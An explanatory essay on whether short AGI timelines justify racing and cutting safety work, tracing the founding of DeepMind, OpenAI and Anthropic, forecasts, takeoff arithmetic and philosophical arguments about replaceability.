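# Short AI timelines as an argument for racing and cutting safety work

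## What is the argument from short timelines to haste?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that performs nearly all cognitive tasks at least as well as skilled humans. Many of the people building AI expect it within a few years. Some of them, along with some government officials, argue that a responsible company or a democratic state must therefore build it before anyone else does, even if that means testing less or skipping normal procedure. AI companies use versions of this argument to explain why they are building technology they also describe as dangerous. Advocates of a state-run AGI project use it to ask for money and urgency, and officials use it to hurry through permits for data centres and power plants.

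An AI timeline is a forecast of when AGI or superintelligence will arrive, and a short timeline puts it within a few years. Superintelligence means AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field. The usual account is that AGI would lead to superintelligence through recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces the next, more capable AI, so progress speeds up. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, thinks this has started. In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he wrote that AI had advanced "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its own successors.

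Alignment is the work of making an AI system pursue the aims its developers or users intend. *An Alien Mind* (2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, adds that an aligned system should also act reasonably when its instructions are unclear or in conflict. Failing at alignment risks loss of control, where humans can no longer correct or stop the systems they have built. A developer that succeeds while its rivals lag behind might gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough superiority to dominate all other actors.

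### The premises

Written out in full, the argument has five premises. "We" stands for whoever is making it, whether a company or a government.

1. AGI is near.
2. Someone will build it whatever we do.
3. Whoever builds it first gains a lasting advantage.
4. We would build it or use it better than the likely alternative.
5. Caution costs us the lead, that is, the time a rival would need to match what the most advanced developer can do today.

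The premise that timelines are short makes the matter urgent, but it does not by itself favour haste. A short timeline leaves little time to beat a rival and just as little to learn how to control the resulting AI, and Amodei cites the recent acceleration as a reason to slow down. The argument needs its other four premises to get from urgency to haste.

The claim that someone will build AGI anyway rules out the option of nobody building it. Amodei relies on this claim in the September essay, writing that to refrain "simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers" or else deprives humanity of the benefits. The remaining choice is who builds it, and a company can then justify going ahead by claiming to be a better builder than the alternative. The strength of that justification depends on who the alternative is. An American company might compare itself with another American company on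 one occasion and with the Chinese government on another, and its case may be much stronger against one than the other.

The argument assumes that the first country to build AGI gains a lasting advantage, which gives the race a finish line. The philosophers Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, point out that nobody speaks of a race for gross domestic product, because no level of output ends the contest. If AGI is like that, a country that gets there second loses some income but can catch up, whereas it may never get another chance if AGI gives the first country a decisive strategic advantage.

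*AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (Axios, 2026) described a consensus among American AI developers that progress may soon require a slowdown, but that no company can risk slowing down alone. How far this holds depends on the size of a company's lead and how long the precaution takes. Two extra weeks of testing cannot erase a six-month lead, but they could erase a ten-day one.

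### Three different conclusions

People draw at least three conclusions from these premises, and the weakest is much easier to defend than the strongest.

The modest conclusion is that a responsible actor should train models at or near the frontier, the highest level of capability so far reached. This assumes that someone will build AGI anyway and that we would do it better. It also assumes that a place at the frontier brings real influence over how AGI turns out, and that one more competitor does not add more danger than that influence removes. It does not require that whoever builds AGI first gains a lasting advantage, since a company in second place can still publish safety methods, hire researchers and advise governments. Pachocki gives such influence as OpenAI's reason for seeking far more computing power after 2017. Amodei takes a similar position in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part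 2* (2026), which calls a pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because, it argues, authoritarian states must not build AI first.

A stronger conclusion is that the responsible actor should go faster than its rivals. This is racing, which means setting the speed of one's AI development mainly to get there before a rival. The case for racing depends on the assumption that arriving first brings a lasting advantage, because otherwise the order of arrival matters little. It also assumes that extra effort will change the order. If every rival speeds up just as much in response, the order stays the same and everyone has less time to prepare.

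Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum set out further reasons that supporters of racing give for speed, then argue against them. Earlier AGI would bring its benefits sooner, for example in medicine. Alignment research may also depend on having advanced models, both to study and to do some of the research, in which case slowing down would delay safety work too. Pachocki says the strongest argument for training much smarter models quickly is the need for systems that can protect against other people's dangerous AI. The points about benefits and alignment research would apply equally to a developer with no competitors, so they give no reason to match a rival's pace. Pachocki accepts the defensive argument but still calls the idea of racing forward at all costs absurd.

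The strongest conclusion is that the responsible actor should lower its standard of care or bypass normal procedure. A company might release a model after fewer tests, or a government might exempt a data centre from environmental review. This conclusion needs all five premises, and the one about caution must hold for the particular step being dropped, which must take enough time to affect the outcome. Dropping the step must also add less danger than coming first averts. Finally, the actor must keep whatever made it the better builder. A company whose claim to be better rests on being careful may not. A democracy's claim can rest instead on how it would use AGI, but its intentions won't matter if it loses control of what it has built.

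Short timelines affect this last conclusion most. A safety rule that delays work by six months seems minor if AGI is thirty years away and ruinous if it is two years away. Kannegieter (2024), in *AI Timelines and National Security*, warned that leaders who expect an existential contest to end within a few years "could potentially rationalize almost anything" to win it. Kannegieter also argued that AGI by 2027 was unlikely because language models could not reason and did long arithmetic badly. Those objections look weaker now, but the warning does not depend on them, since it concerns what leaders do when they believe in a deadline, whether or not the deadline is real.

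In practice the conclusions are hard to separate. Amodei's January 2026 essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, discusses how humanity might get through the arrival of very powerful AI. The news site Semafor summarised its advice to democracies as moving fast enough to outpace autocracies but carefully enough to avoid catastrophe. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, read it as a commitment to racing on the ground that others will go ahead regardless. Amodei's November essay rejects that reading, saying that Anthropic's strategy "does not mean rushing to build safe AI faster than others" can build the unsafe kind. But it also grants that the strategy works better for the leading company and that being ahead accelerates the whole field. A company that takes part to gain influence therefore always has a reason to want to lead.

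### Why the time after AGI matters more for the lead

"Short timelines" usually refers to the time until AGI. The value of arriving first depends much more on the time between AGI and superintelligence, a period researchers call takeoff. Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecasting researcher, focuses on this distinction in *Not all short timelines are created equal*, published in Planned Obsolescence. She suspects that many people who are relaxed about AI risk now expect AGI as soon as worried people do, but disagree with them about what happens after AGI.

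Cotra proposes to measure takeoff by progress in physical technology. Suppose that in 2028 AI can do all the intellectual work of scientists in fields such as batteries, materials and robotics. The measure is how many years these fields would have needed, at their average pace over the past twenty years, to make the progress they would then make in each calendar year.

On the fast view, AI that fully automates AI research sets off a feedback loop in software and becomes vastly superhuman within months, while physical technology hardly changes. Then inventions that would have taken humans centuries arrive in months, weeks or days. On the slow view, the feedback loop also requires machines to take over the physical side of making AI, so it takes years. Many sceptics expect no takeoff. They think automated science would make research modestly faster or only sustain its present pace.

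How much a lead matters to a racer depends on how fast technology is advancing. Suppose it advances *k* times as fast as it used to, and the leader is *L* calendar years ahead of a rival on the same path. The leader's technology is then ahead by *k* × *L* years of progress at the old pace. With a six-month lead and *k* at 1.5, the gap is nine months, about what separates ordinary competitors. If *k* is 10, the gap is five years. If *k* is 400, it is two centuries, and a government with weapons two centuries ahead of everyone else's could probably impose its will. These values of *k* are illustrations, and the calculation assumes that the rival cannot steal or copy the leader's work and that the leader can manufacture what its AI designs. Still, two people who both expect AGI in 2028 can disagree completely about whether a six-month lead is worth taking risks for, because they may expect different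 values of *k*.

A fast takeoff also strengthens the case for restraint, because it leaves less time to notice that a system is misaligned. Cotra would welcome a slowdown that gave the world a year or two to absorb the technology of 2100 before it had to deal with that of 2200. A small lead is most valuable if takeoff is fast, but that is also when a mistake by the leader is most dangerous. Someone who expects no takeoff has little reason to race or to slow down.

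### What companies said about timing in late 2026

OpenAI has published a target date for a milestone on the way to recursive self-improvement, rather than for AGI itself. In *Research acceleration* (2026), dated 6 September, OpenAI said that it had reached its goal of building an "automated research intern". This system carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI was aiming to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Fortune (2026) described this as a system that could set its own research questions. OpenAI added that it did not yet know how to safely reach full self-improvement with aligned systems.

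Newer figures from OpenAI show uneven progress. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the company's agents finished 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. They failed three quarters of the time at complex coding for inference, which means running a finished model.

Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, told the Wall Street Journal in October 2026 that AGI, by which he means a system with all the cognitive abilities of the human mind, was two to three years away. In June his estimate had been three to five years, according to the Chinese news site 澎湃新闻, in *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026). The change is smaller than it sounds, because the October forecast falls within an earlier range. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum had already quoted Hassabis in 2025 as saying "three to five years",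 which meant roughly 2028 to 2030.

Company leaders have a commercial interest in sounding close to AGI, but the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that sells no models, also shortened its timelines during 2026. Its best-known forecaster, Daniel Kokotajlo, moved his median forecast for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid 2028. The group defines this as the point when an AGI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than give up AI for coding.

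When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, its president, Greg Brockman, said he personally believed the company had already reached AGI, but he left users to decide, as Axios reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). The ARC Prize Foundation, whose reasoning test Brockman had cited, declined to call the model AGI. The AI researcher Toby Walsh told Information Age (2026) that the test covers only one part of human intelligence.

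This dispute over the word "AGI" matters to the argument for haste, which assumes that AGI is near and that it brings a lasting advantage. If Astra is AGI, then AGI has arrived and OpenAI does not dominate anyone. Planned Obsolescence notes that the people with the very shortest timelines tend to be forecasting a milder kind of AGI. The argument works only if both premises are true of the same kind of AGI, but the first is easiest to defend for a mild version and the second for a very strong one.

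Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta, rejects the claim that the current kind of AI system is close to AGI. The newspaper To Vima reported in June 2026 that he expects models built on language prediction never to rival human intelligence, and that he has compared their intelligence to a cat's. That comparison is hard to reconcile with agents that complete days of research work, but LeCun could still be right that such models will stop short of AGI. If so, a developer that cuts safety work in a race to build larger language models is taking risks for a goal those models won't reach.

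### Who makes the argument and who rejects it

Leaders of frontier AI companies make the argument most often, usually to support taking part in the race and sometimes to argue that democracies should reach AGI first. In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the most influential case for it as national strategy, writing that "the free world's very survival" was at stake. That year the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme to reach AGI, modelled on the Manhattan Project. The White House put "Winning the Race" in the title of its AI plan in 2025.

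Opponents disagree with different parts of the argument. LeCun denies that the current approach leads to AGI. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum grant most of what racers assume, for the sake of argument, and still conclude that racing is in nobody's interest. Other opponents accept that AGI is near and want pacing, which means deliberately slowing capabilities without halting them, so that safety work can keep up. More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed a petition along those lines by the end of July 2026. By the autumn, Amodei and Pachocki were also calling for a slower pace, while Anthropic and OpenAI kept competing at the frontier.

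## Why did people worried about AGI found companies to build it?

DeepMind (2010), OpenAI (2015) and Anthropic (2021) were all founded by people who thought AGI might go catastrophically wrong and decided to build it themselves. They accepted the modest conclusion that a responsible builder should be at the frontier because somebody will be there anyway. The founders of OpenAI and Anthropic also knew who else would be there. OpenAI's founders did not trust Google, which had bought DeepMind, and Anthropic's founders had left OpenAI.

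### DeepMind and the sale to Google

In December 2009, the blogger Al Fin reported in *Another Prediction for Human-Level AI* that Shane Legg expected human-level AI around 2025 to 2028, with a 90% chance of it arriving between 2018 and 2036. The next year, Legg founded DeepMind in London with Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman.

Legg told an interviewer in 2011 that AI was his number one risk for the century, with an engineered pathogen close behind. He guessed that the chance of badly made AI wiping out humanity soon after reaching human level was anywhere from 5% to 50%. He still did not think researchers could solve safety first and build afterwards. Nobody agreed on what intelligence was or how a human-level system would work, so he expected abstract work on making one safe to be very shaky. On this view, building AGI and learning to make it safe are partly the same project, which is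 a reason to do research on AGI but a weaker reason to start a company that aims to finish it. Legg also said that by the time mainstream researchers took the risk seriously, large companies or governments might be secretly panicking and entering an arms race.

Hassabis talked more about the benefits. For years, DeepMind described its plan as solving intelligence and then using it to solve everything else. Hodson (2019), in *DeepMind and Google*, describes him hesitating before he said "AGI" on stage at a conference in August 2010. According to *Book review: The Infinity Machine*, which discusses Sebastian Mallaby's biography of Hassabis, he hoped that a single team would do the work, which would have left nobody to race against.

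DeepMind needed computing power and money, so it sold itself to Google in January 2014, but its founders attached conditions. 9to5Google, drawing on Hodson's reporting, describes a contract called the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement, which stopped Google from unilaterally taking control of DeepMind's intellectual property. An ethics board would have sole control of any AGI DeepMind made, "whenever it may be created".

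It is much less clear whether the board ever did anything. The Guardian repeatedly asked who sat on it and got one answer on the record, in January 2016, when Hassabis said that the board had convened, was "progressing very well" and was internal. But the AI researcher Andreas Kirsch, in a timeline reproduced in *Demis Hassabis on the New Coming Age*, says the board met once, informally, in 2015 and was effectively defunct after that. His timeline also covers Google's 2018 AI principles, which excluded weapons and surveillance. Google dropped those exclusions in 2025 and signed a Pentagon contract in 2026.

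Alex Turner, a researcher who resigned over that contract, writes in *Why I Left Google DeepMind* that he had wanted the company to keep its commitment against supporting killer robots. Hassabis maintains that the company's principles have not changed, but he had given up on formal safeguards some time before. Kirsch quotes him as saying that "safety isn't about governance structures" and that it was better to put energy into building trust with Google than into negotiating them. He may be right that a contract cannot bind a parent company that owns the computers, but that is a reason not to sell to one. The founders of OpenAI drew roughly that lesson.

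### OpenAI and the fear of Google

The reasoning behind OpenAI is unusually well documented because Elon Musk later sued the company, and the case made its founders' private messages public. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* collects these messages and others that OpenAI released itself.

On 25 May 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote to Musk that he thought it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI. In that case, he said, it seemed "good for someone other than Google to do it first". He proposed a "Manhattan Project for AI", whose technology would belong to the world through a nonprofit. Musk answered that it was probably worth a conversation.

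In his email, Altman gives two premises of the argument for haste: that someone will build AGI regardless, and that we would do it better. He also hints at a third, that coming first matters. He doesn't say when AGI will arrive. Google's lead made the matter urgent in 2015, and the forecasts of imminent AGI came later, when the founders needed money.

In June Altman suggested that five people, including himself, Musk and Bill Gates, should decide how to use the technology whenever it was unclear what would be good for the world. He also wanted safety to be "a first-class requirement". An email that OpenAI has also published shows that by November the planned bylaws would bar anyone from releasing potentially dangerous technology without the board's consent.

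Musk feared that one company, and really one man, would control AGI. "Deepmind is causing me extreme mental stress", he wrote in February 2016, adding that a DeepMind victory would be very bad news because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". The messages contain little evidence that Hassabis held this philosophy, but they do show that the fear quickly turned into ordinary competition. On the day OpenAI launched, in December 2015, Altman heard that DeepMind was preparing huge counteroffers to OpenAI's staff, and OpenAI raised everyone's salary by $100,000.

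OpenAI announced that it would counter concentrated power by spreading the technology widely. Three weeks after the launch, a correspondent whose name is redacted in court papers warned Musk that giving away powerful AI might increase the danger. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's research chief, largely agreed. He argued that if AI improved very suddenly, and safe AI was harder to build than unsafe AI, openness would help someone unscrupulous with a lot of hardware. Musk replied "Yup" when Sutskever wrote that OpenAI would therefore become less open as AGI approached, and that sharing research was good for recruitment in the meantime.

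### The quarrel over control

In July 2017 Sutskever told Musk that progress depended on computing power, and that OpenAI needed to "lock down an overwhelming hardware advantage". If OpenAI found the money, he said, it would have a real chance of setting the conditions under which AGI was created. A nonprofit funded by donations could hardly pay for that much hardware, so the founders began to design a for-profit company.

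The same month, Musk forwarded a news report on China's plan to lead the world in AI by 2030 and commented that the Chinese would do whatever it took to obtain OpenAI's work. Greg Brockman, another co-founder, agreed completely. He sketched a path from nonprofit to for-profit to "government project", but left the date of the last step open. The rival that might build AGI instead was now sometimes Google and sometimes China. The exchange already outlined the case for a national project, seven years before it became a public cause.

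The negotiations broke down over who would run the company. Musk wanted more than half the equity and "initial control", which he said would dilute quickly until he had about a quarter of the influence on a large board. On 20 September Sutskever and Brockman objected in writing. They told him that OpenAI existed "to avoid an AGI dictatorship" and that, since he and they both feared one under Hassabis, it was a bad idea to create a structure in which Musk could become the dictator. They also had doubts about Altman, and asked whether AGI was truly his main motivation and why he cared so much about the title of chief executive. Musk replied nine minutes later that he had had enough. He left the board in February 2018.

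OpenAI's founders set out to keep AGI away from a man they distrusted, but less than two years later they were also unwilling to trust each other with it. In the letter, the writers also admit that they hadn't pressed the question of control earlier because of the prospect of financial return.

Musk's lawsuit accused OpenAI of betraying its mission by adding a for-profit arm. On 18 May 2026, after three weeks of testimony in Oakland, California, a nine-person jury deliberated for two hours and found that Musk had missed the three-year deadline for suing. Goldman (2026), in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*, notes that the jury did not rule on the merits. The verdict was advisory, but the judge accepted it the same day, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026).

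Musk vowed to appeal. The judge thought there was plenty of evidence for the jury's finding, and her remarks suggested that an appeal would be difficult, according to Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026). According to PBS's *Jury throws out Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*, Altman and the other co-founders maintained that Musk had known of the plans all along. The 2017 messages support them at least in showing that Musk was bargaining for control of a for-profit OpenAI.

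### The promise to stop competing

In its Charter, a short statement of its principles published in April 2018, OpenAI wrote that it feared a race in the late stages of AGI development "without time for adequate safety precautions". If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would therefore stop competing with that project and start assisting it. OpenAI would work out the details in case-by-case agreements, but a typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

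OpenAI had made the unusual promise to give way to a competitor. In March 2019, it set up a for-profit arm that capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their stake. A draft of the announcement repeated that OpenAI was willing to merge with a competing project even if investors got nothing. Four years later, OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* still listed the promise among the features meant to keep the company's incentives in line with a good outcome.

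The Charter's promise to stand aside for a rival is weaker than it looks. OpenAI itself judges whether the rival is value-aligned, and its founders started the company because they thought the obvious rival was not. The rival must also get close to AGI "before we do", so OpenAI doesn't have to stand aside if several companies approach AGI together, even though that is the kind of late race the Charter describes. The Charter also says that OpenAI must be at the cutting edge of capabilities because advocacy alone would not be enough, and if OpenAI stays there, no rival will meet the condition.

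The two-year trigger has since nearly been met. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028* reported his estimate in late 2025. He was talking about the whole field, not DeepMind in particular. If Brockman is right that OpenAI is already there, no rival got there first.

In April 2026 OpenAI issued a new statement of principles. Desmarais (2026), in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here’s what’s changing*, found no mention in it of stepping aside. Instead, OpenAI says it expects to work with governments and other AGI projects to solve serious safety problems "before proceeding further". The Charter, which contains the old promise to step aside, was still on OpenAI's website in June, so the company had not formally withdrawn that promise.

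### Anthropic

Dario Amodei went into AI in 2014 because he thought it would eventually speed up medical research. He soon began working on its risks as well, and became vice-president of research at OpenAI. At the end of 2020 he left with several colleagues, and they started Anthropic in 2021. He told the podcaster Lex Fridman in 2024 that he left because it was unproductive to keep arguing with someone else's vision of how to build AI, and better to go with people he trusted and try his own. He said OpenAI's partnership with Microsoft was not the reason.

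Anthropic set out its case in a March 2023 essay, *Core Views on AI Safety*. It expected AI to have effects on the scale of the industrial revolution, perhaps starting within the coming decade. It warned that nobody yet knew how to make very powerful systems reliably safe, and that a race could push companies or nations into deploying systems they could not trust. Much like Legg in 2011, Anthropic argued for building such systems anyway because the most serious safety problems might appear only in AI near human level, and researchers would need such models to study them. Legg had been talking about systems that did not yet exist, but Anthropic had finished the first version of Claude in 2022 and at first kept it for safety research, partly to avoid speeding up the field.

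Anthropic made a different argument to investors. In April 2023 the news site TechCrunch reported on a fundraising deck in which the company predicted that the companies training the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch up afterwards. The deck adds a premise that *Core Views* does not need, that the leaders' advantage would last, and this sets a deadline for getting ahead. Companies exaggerate when they raise money, and the deck may reflect what investors wanted to hear more than what the founders believed, but Anthropic used this version of the argument to raise the money for its computers.

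In his November 2026 essay, Amodei gives a reason for founding Anthropic that does not depend on winning the race. He thought the chance of disaster depended on how developers trained and tested their models and whether they were willing to hold one back, while people who asked him whether AI's benefits were worth its risks treated that chance as fixed. He argues that a careful company could lower the risk from everyone's models by publishing its methods and making rivals copy its practices, which he calls a race to the top. He also writes that Anthropic would stop if it ever concluded that nobody could build AI safely. Amodei wrote this as chief executive almost six years after the founding, so it is weaker evidence of what the founders thought in 2021 than a document from the time would be. His account is consistent with *Core Views* but fits the deck rather badly.

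### How the forecasts turned out

Legg's forecast has held up best so far, though it could still be wrong. He still gives a 50% chance of AGI by 2028, but he means minimal AGI, an agent that can do the cognitive tasks most people typically do. He expects full AGI, which could also do things like invent new scientific theories, three to six years later. AGI in the usual sense lies between the two, so it could arrive after 2028 even if he is right.

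OpenAI's founders expected faster progress. In a July 2017 email, Sutskever predicted that within three years robotics would be "completely solved", AI would consistently win programming competitions and prove a long-standing unproven theorem, and there would be convincing chatbots. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, the successes in mathematics and programming took longer, and robotics remains unsolved. Sutskever also thought computers might be powerful enough for AGI in as little as four years, with another two to four years of experiments to find the right algorithm, which meant 2023 to 2025 at the earliest. Brockman was more cautious in a January 2018 message to Musk, saying that he and Sutskever could persuade reputable people that AGI might really happen within ten years.

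Sutskever was right that computing power would drive progress, but he badly underestimated the cost. He believed OpenAI could ultimately build AGI with less than $10 billion of hardware. In March 2026 the company closed a single funding round of $122 billion, according to Tom's Hardware's *Jury throws out Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*. Not all of that money buys hardware, but the size of the round shows why a nonprofit meant to be free of financial obligations ended up with some of the largest in the industry.

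The founders' predictions about safety were their least accurate. In the same July 2017 email, Sutskever promised to "completely solve" adversarial examples, inputs altered slightly to fool a model, by the end of August. Six months later, Brockman wrote that OpenAI was on course to solve safety, at least in broad terms, within three years. Neither prediction came true, as OpenAI's September 2026 admission about self-improvement shows. Some of the optimism was salesmanship, since these messages went to a donor whom the company badly wanted to keep. Even so, the capabilities arrived a few years late, while the solution to safety has not arrived. This is awkward for the founders, who justified taking part by arguing that they could make AGI safe.

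### Did they only add more racers?

An obvious objection is that people who feared a race kept starting new companies, each of which gave the others another rival to beat. Musk has now done this twice, the second time with xAI in 2023. The Next Web's *Musk loses OpenAI lawsuit* reports that OpenAI's lawyers called his suit a tactic to slow a rival, which he denied. According to *Book review*, Hassabis was angry about the founding of OpenAI, which he saw as a breach of good faith.

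From the start, OpenAI's founders' reason for building AGI was that they wanted it to have more than one builder. Brockman suggested to Musk in March 2016 that many AI agents of roughly equal ability "could keep any one bad actor in check". Altman made a similar argument in April 2026, when he compared AGI to a "ring of power" that makes people do crazy things and wrote that the only solution was to share the technology broadly so that nobody has the ring.

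This is a reasonable answer to the fear of dictatorship, but it does not help with accidents, because each additional developer might also lose control of its systems. It also assumes that the newcomer can balance the leader. Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who had moved from OpenAI to Tesla, doubted this in January 2018. He told Musk that a company too poor to compete with Google but still publishing its research might be making things worse by helping Google for free.

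Amodei instead defends Anthropic by claiming that it could leave the world with less total risk than if it had never existed, despite speeding up the field. This could well be true, but it relies on a comparison with a world nobody can observe, in which Anthropic's founders stayed at OpenAI or left AI altogether. Anthropic's own restraint doesn't settle the matter either, because its rivals respond to what they think it will do. *Book review* recounts that OpenAI released ChatGPT in some haste after hearing a false rumour that Anthropic was about to launch a similar product. Hassabis described the situation as "wartime" to Mallaby five months later.

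## Does "someone worse will build it" justify building it?

Amodei defends Anthropic with the counterfactual argument that taking part in the race is right if it lowers the total risk of catastrophe compared with staying out. A company can pass this test without being safe, as long as the total risk is lower after accounting for how its rivals respond.

People who make the argument usually give two reasons to expect an improvement. Safety researchers need frontier models to study, and a company that trains its own never has to ask a rival for access. A company at the frontier can also raise standards across the industry. The first reason has become weaker because outsiders can sometimes get access too. Anthropic has begun working with independent evaluators and has promised them the kind of access its employees have, though such evaluators still need a company's permission.

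### A worked example

Some invented numbers show how the argument works. Suppose a careful builder has a 30% chance of reaching AGI first if a company stays out of the race, and a 40% chance if it enters. The risk of catastrophe is 15% if a careful builder gets there first and 30% if a careless one does. If the company stays out, the total risk is 0.3 × 15% + 0.7 × 30% = 25.5%. If it enters, the total risk is 0.4 × 15% + 0.6 × 30% = 24%, so by this argument it should enter.

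But a new competitor may also make everyone rush, including itself. If rushing adds two percentage points to both risks, they rise to 17% and 32%. The total is then 26%, so the new competitor's entry did harm.

The numbers are only illustrative, since nobody knows the real ones. Entry moves ten points of probability from builders with a 30% risk to builders with a 15% risk, which lowers the overall risk by 10% × 15 = 1.5 points. Entry therefore helps if the hurry it causes adds less than 1.5 points of risk and harms if it adds more. Here the hurry adds two points, so a founder can be right that a careful company is twice as safe as its competitors and still make the world more dangerous by starting one.

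*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that falling behind led players to choose unsafe development. They chose between safe and unsafe development in a race of at least five rounds. After that, each further round had a one in five chance of being the last, so players could not tell how much time they had left. The experiment compared three levels of risk to see whether the danger, the players' attitude to risk or their position in the race drove their choices. It was a small-scale study, and nobody has measured how much one more competitor speeds up the others.

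People playing a game have far less at stake than a company does, but OpenAI reacted similarly when it hurried the release of ChatGPT because of a false rumour about Anthropic. If companies behave like the players, an entrant speeds up its rivals most when it overtakes them. This is a problem for the counterfactual argument, because a careful company can improve the odds of a careful builder coming first only if it is a serious contender.

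### The race to the top

The race to the top is meant to reduce a different number in the example, the risk from careless builders. In his November 2026 essay, Amodei defines it as setting an example of responsible practice and relying on "market-like forces" to make other companies follow. He illustrates this mainly with recruitment. He asks people who join Anthropic because of a responsible practice to give that reason to the companies they turned down. Once a few have done this, he writes, the other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and the media sometimes have the same effect.

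If this works, it can offset the risk from a good deal of hurry. Suppose that entry hurries everyone as before, but careless builders also copy enough good practice to bring their risk back down from 32% to 30%. The total risk is then 24.8%, which is lower than if one stays out. Careless builders still come first 60% of the time, so even small improvements in their behaviour have a large effect on the total. Cutting their risk by less than one percentage point would be enough to break even.

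Amodei's evidence for the recruiting effect is his own experience, and a company that becomes interested in a practice may still not adopt it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, calls the effect "a cool dynamic" and thinks it usually does good, but he worries that candidates may praise a practice to look like a good fit for Anthropic, which would mislead rivals about what recruits care about. The method also seems better suited to some practices than others. A rival can easily copy a published safety report that job candidates admire, but a precaution that delays Anthropic by two months will probably delay the rival by about as much.

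Mowshowitz's main objection is that Anthropic is racing to superintelligence in order to race to the top, and is drawing its rivals into both races. He thinks this isn't worth it because Anthropic's "top" is "woefully inadequate". In terms of the example, he doubts that a careful builder's risk is anywhere near as low as 15%. If it were 25%, entry would lower the overall risk by only half a percentage point, and even a mild speed-up would cancel that.

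Amodei believes that the right choices can make the risks very small. Mowshowitz complains that Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it. Mowshowitz does accept that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, and the two disagree mainly about whether the same kind of careful work will be enough for much more powerful AI.

Mowshowitz also points out that a company can race to the top from second place, and Amodei concedes this in a footnote. A company that only wanted higher standards would therefore have some reason to hold back, at least when its lead was making others go faster. Amodei replies that Anthropic has often given up revenue or substantial parts of its commercial lead for its mission. Mowshowitz concludes that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing when that requires a sacrifice and sometimes doesn't.

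### "If I don't do it, someone else will"

Scientists who worked on weapons used a similar defence long before there were AI companies. The philosopher Jonathan Glover examined it in a 1975 paper, *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It*. He imagines a scientist who takes a job developing chemical and biological weapons. The scientist agrees that it would be better if his country did no such research, but points out, correctly, that someone else will do it if he refuses. Glover notes that a contract killer or a police torturer could use the same excuse, since somebody will always take those jobs. Most people would not take the excuse seriously in those cases, but anyone who judges actions by their consequences will find it hard to say what is wrong with it.

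A common retort is to ask what would happen if everyone did the same. Glover doubts that this helps. The philosopher David Lyons had argued that a full description of the scientist's choice must include the fact that a replacement is waiting. With that included, asking what would happen if everyone made the choice gives the same answer as asking what would happen if one person did. Leaving out what others will do can lead to disaster. In Glover's example, a country in a balance of terror disarms without considering how other countries will respond, and is annihilated.

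Glover found side effects a more promising answer to the scientist. If the scientist refuses the job, he could do something useful elsewhere, which his replacement might not have done. Taking the job makes weapons research more respectable among colleagues who value his opinion, whereas refusing on principle may make it less respectable and lets him campaign against it without looking like a hypocrite. Some side effects reinforce themselves in what Glover calls spirals, as when people sell a currency because others are selling it.

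Glover admits that side effects won't always decide whether someone should take the job. An obscure scientist with a large family and no other prospects might be right to take it, whereas a refusal by someone as famous as Bertrand Russell could matter enormously. The founders of AI companies are closer to Russell, because when prominent people warn that AGI could be catastrophic and then start a company to build it, they make building it more respectable. Each new company can also prompt others to start their own.

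A company might answer that it speeds up the race too little to matter. In a story by Glover, a hundred bandits come to a village where a hundred people are each about to eat a bowl of a hundred beans. Each bandit takes one bean from every bowl, which leaves the villagers with nothing to eat. No villager would notice the loss of a single bean, so every bandit can claim to have harmed nobody. Glover concludes that each bandit is responsible for a hundredth of the harm, and the same reasoning applies to companies that each speed up the race slightly.

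Two years before Glover's paper, Bernard Williams objected to settling such questions by results alone. In his best-known example, a chemist called George opposes chemical weapons but could take a job developing them. If he doesn't, a keener scientist will. In *Against Utilitarianism*, Williams argues that utilitarianism leaves out the idea that each of us is specially responsible for what we do ourselves. Glover replied that someone who refuses in order to keep their own hands clean may leave other people worse off. He thought we can admire the character of a person who refuses and still believe the refusal was wrong.

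The philosopher William MacAskill later defended people who take such jobs for good reasons. In *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference* (2013), he argues that people should compare what they would do in a job with what their replacement would do. His strongest case is Oskar Schindler, who ran munitions factories for the Nazis less efficiently than someone else would have and used the money to save 1,200 Jews. MacAskill still rules out some jobs, such as hit man, and holds that anyone who does at least as much harm as their replacement needs a much larger benefit to justify it.

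Schindler and George each fill a position that someone else would have filled. The founders of a new AI company instead create a new position. If they stay out, nobody has to take their place, and the race has one fewer competitor. Even if someone else will build AGI whatever they do, it doesn't follow that someone else would have started an equally fast company. An employee's case is closer to George's. If a safety researcher turns down a job at a frontier company, the company will probably hire someone else, who may be less careful.

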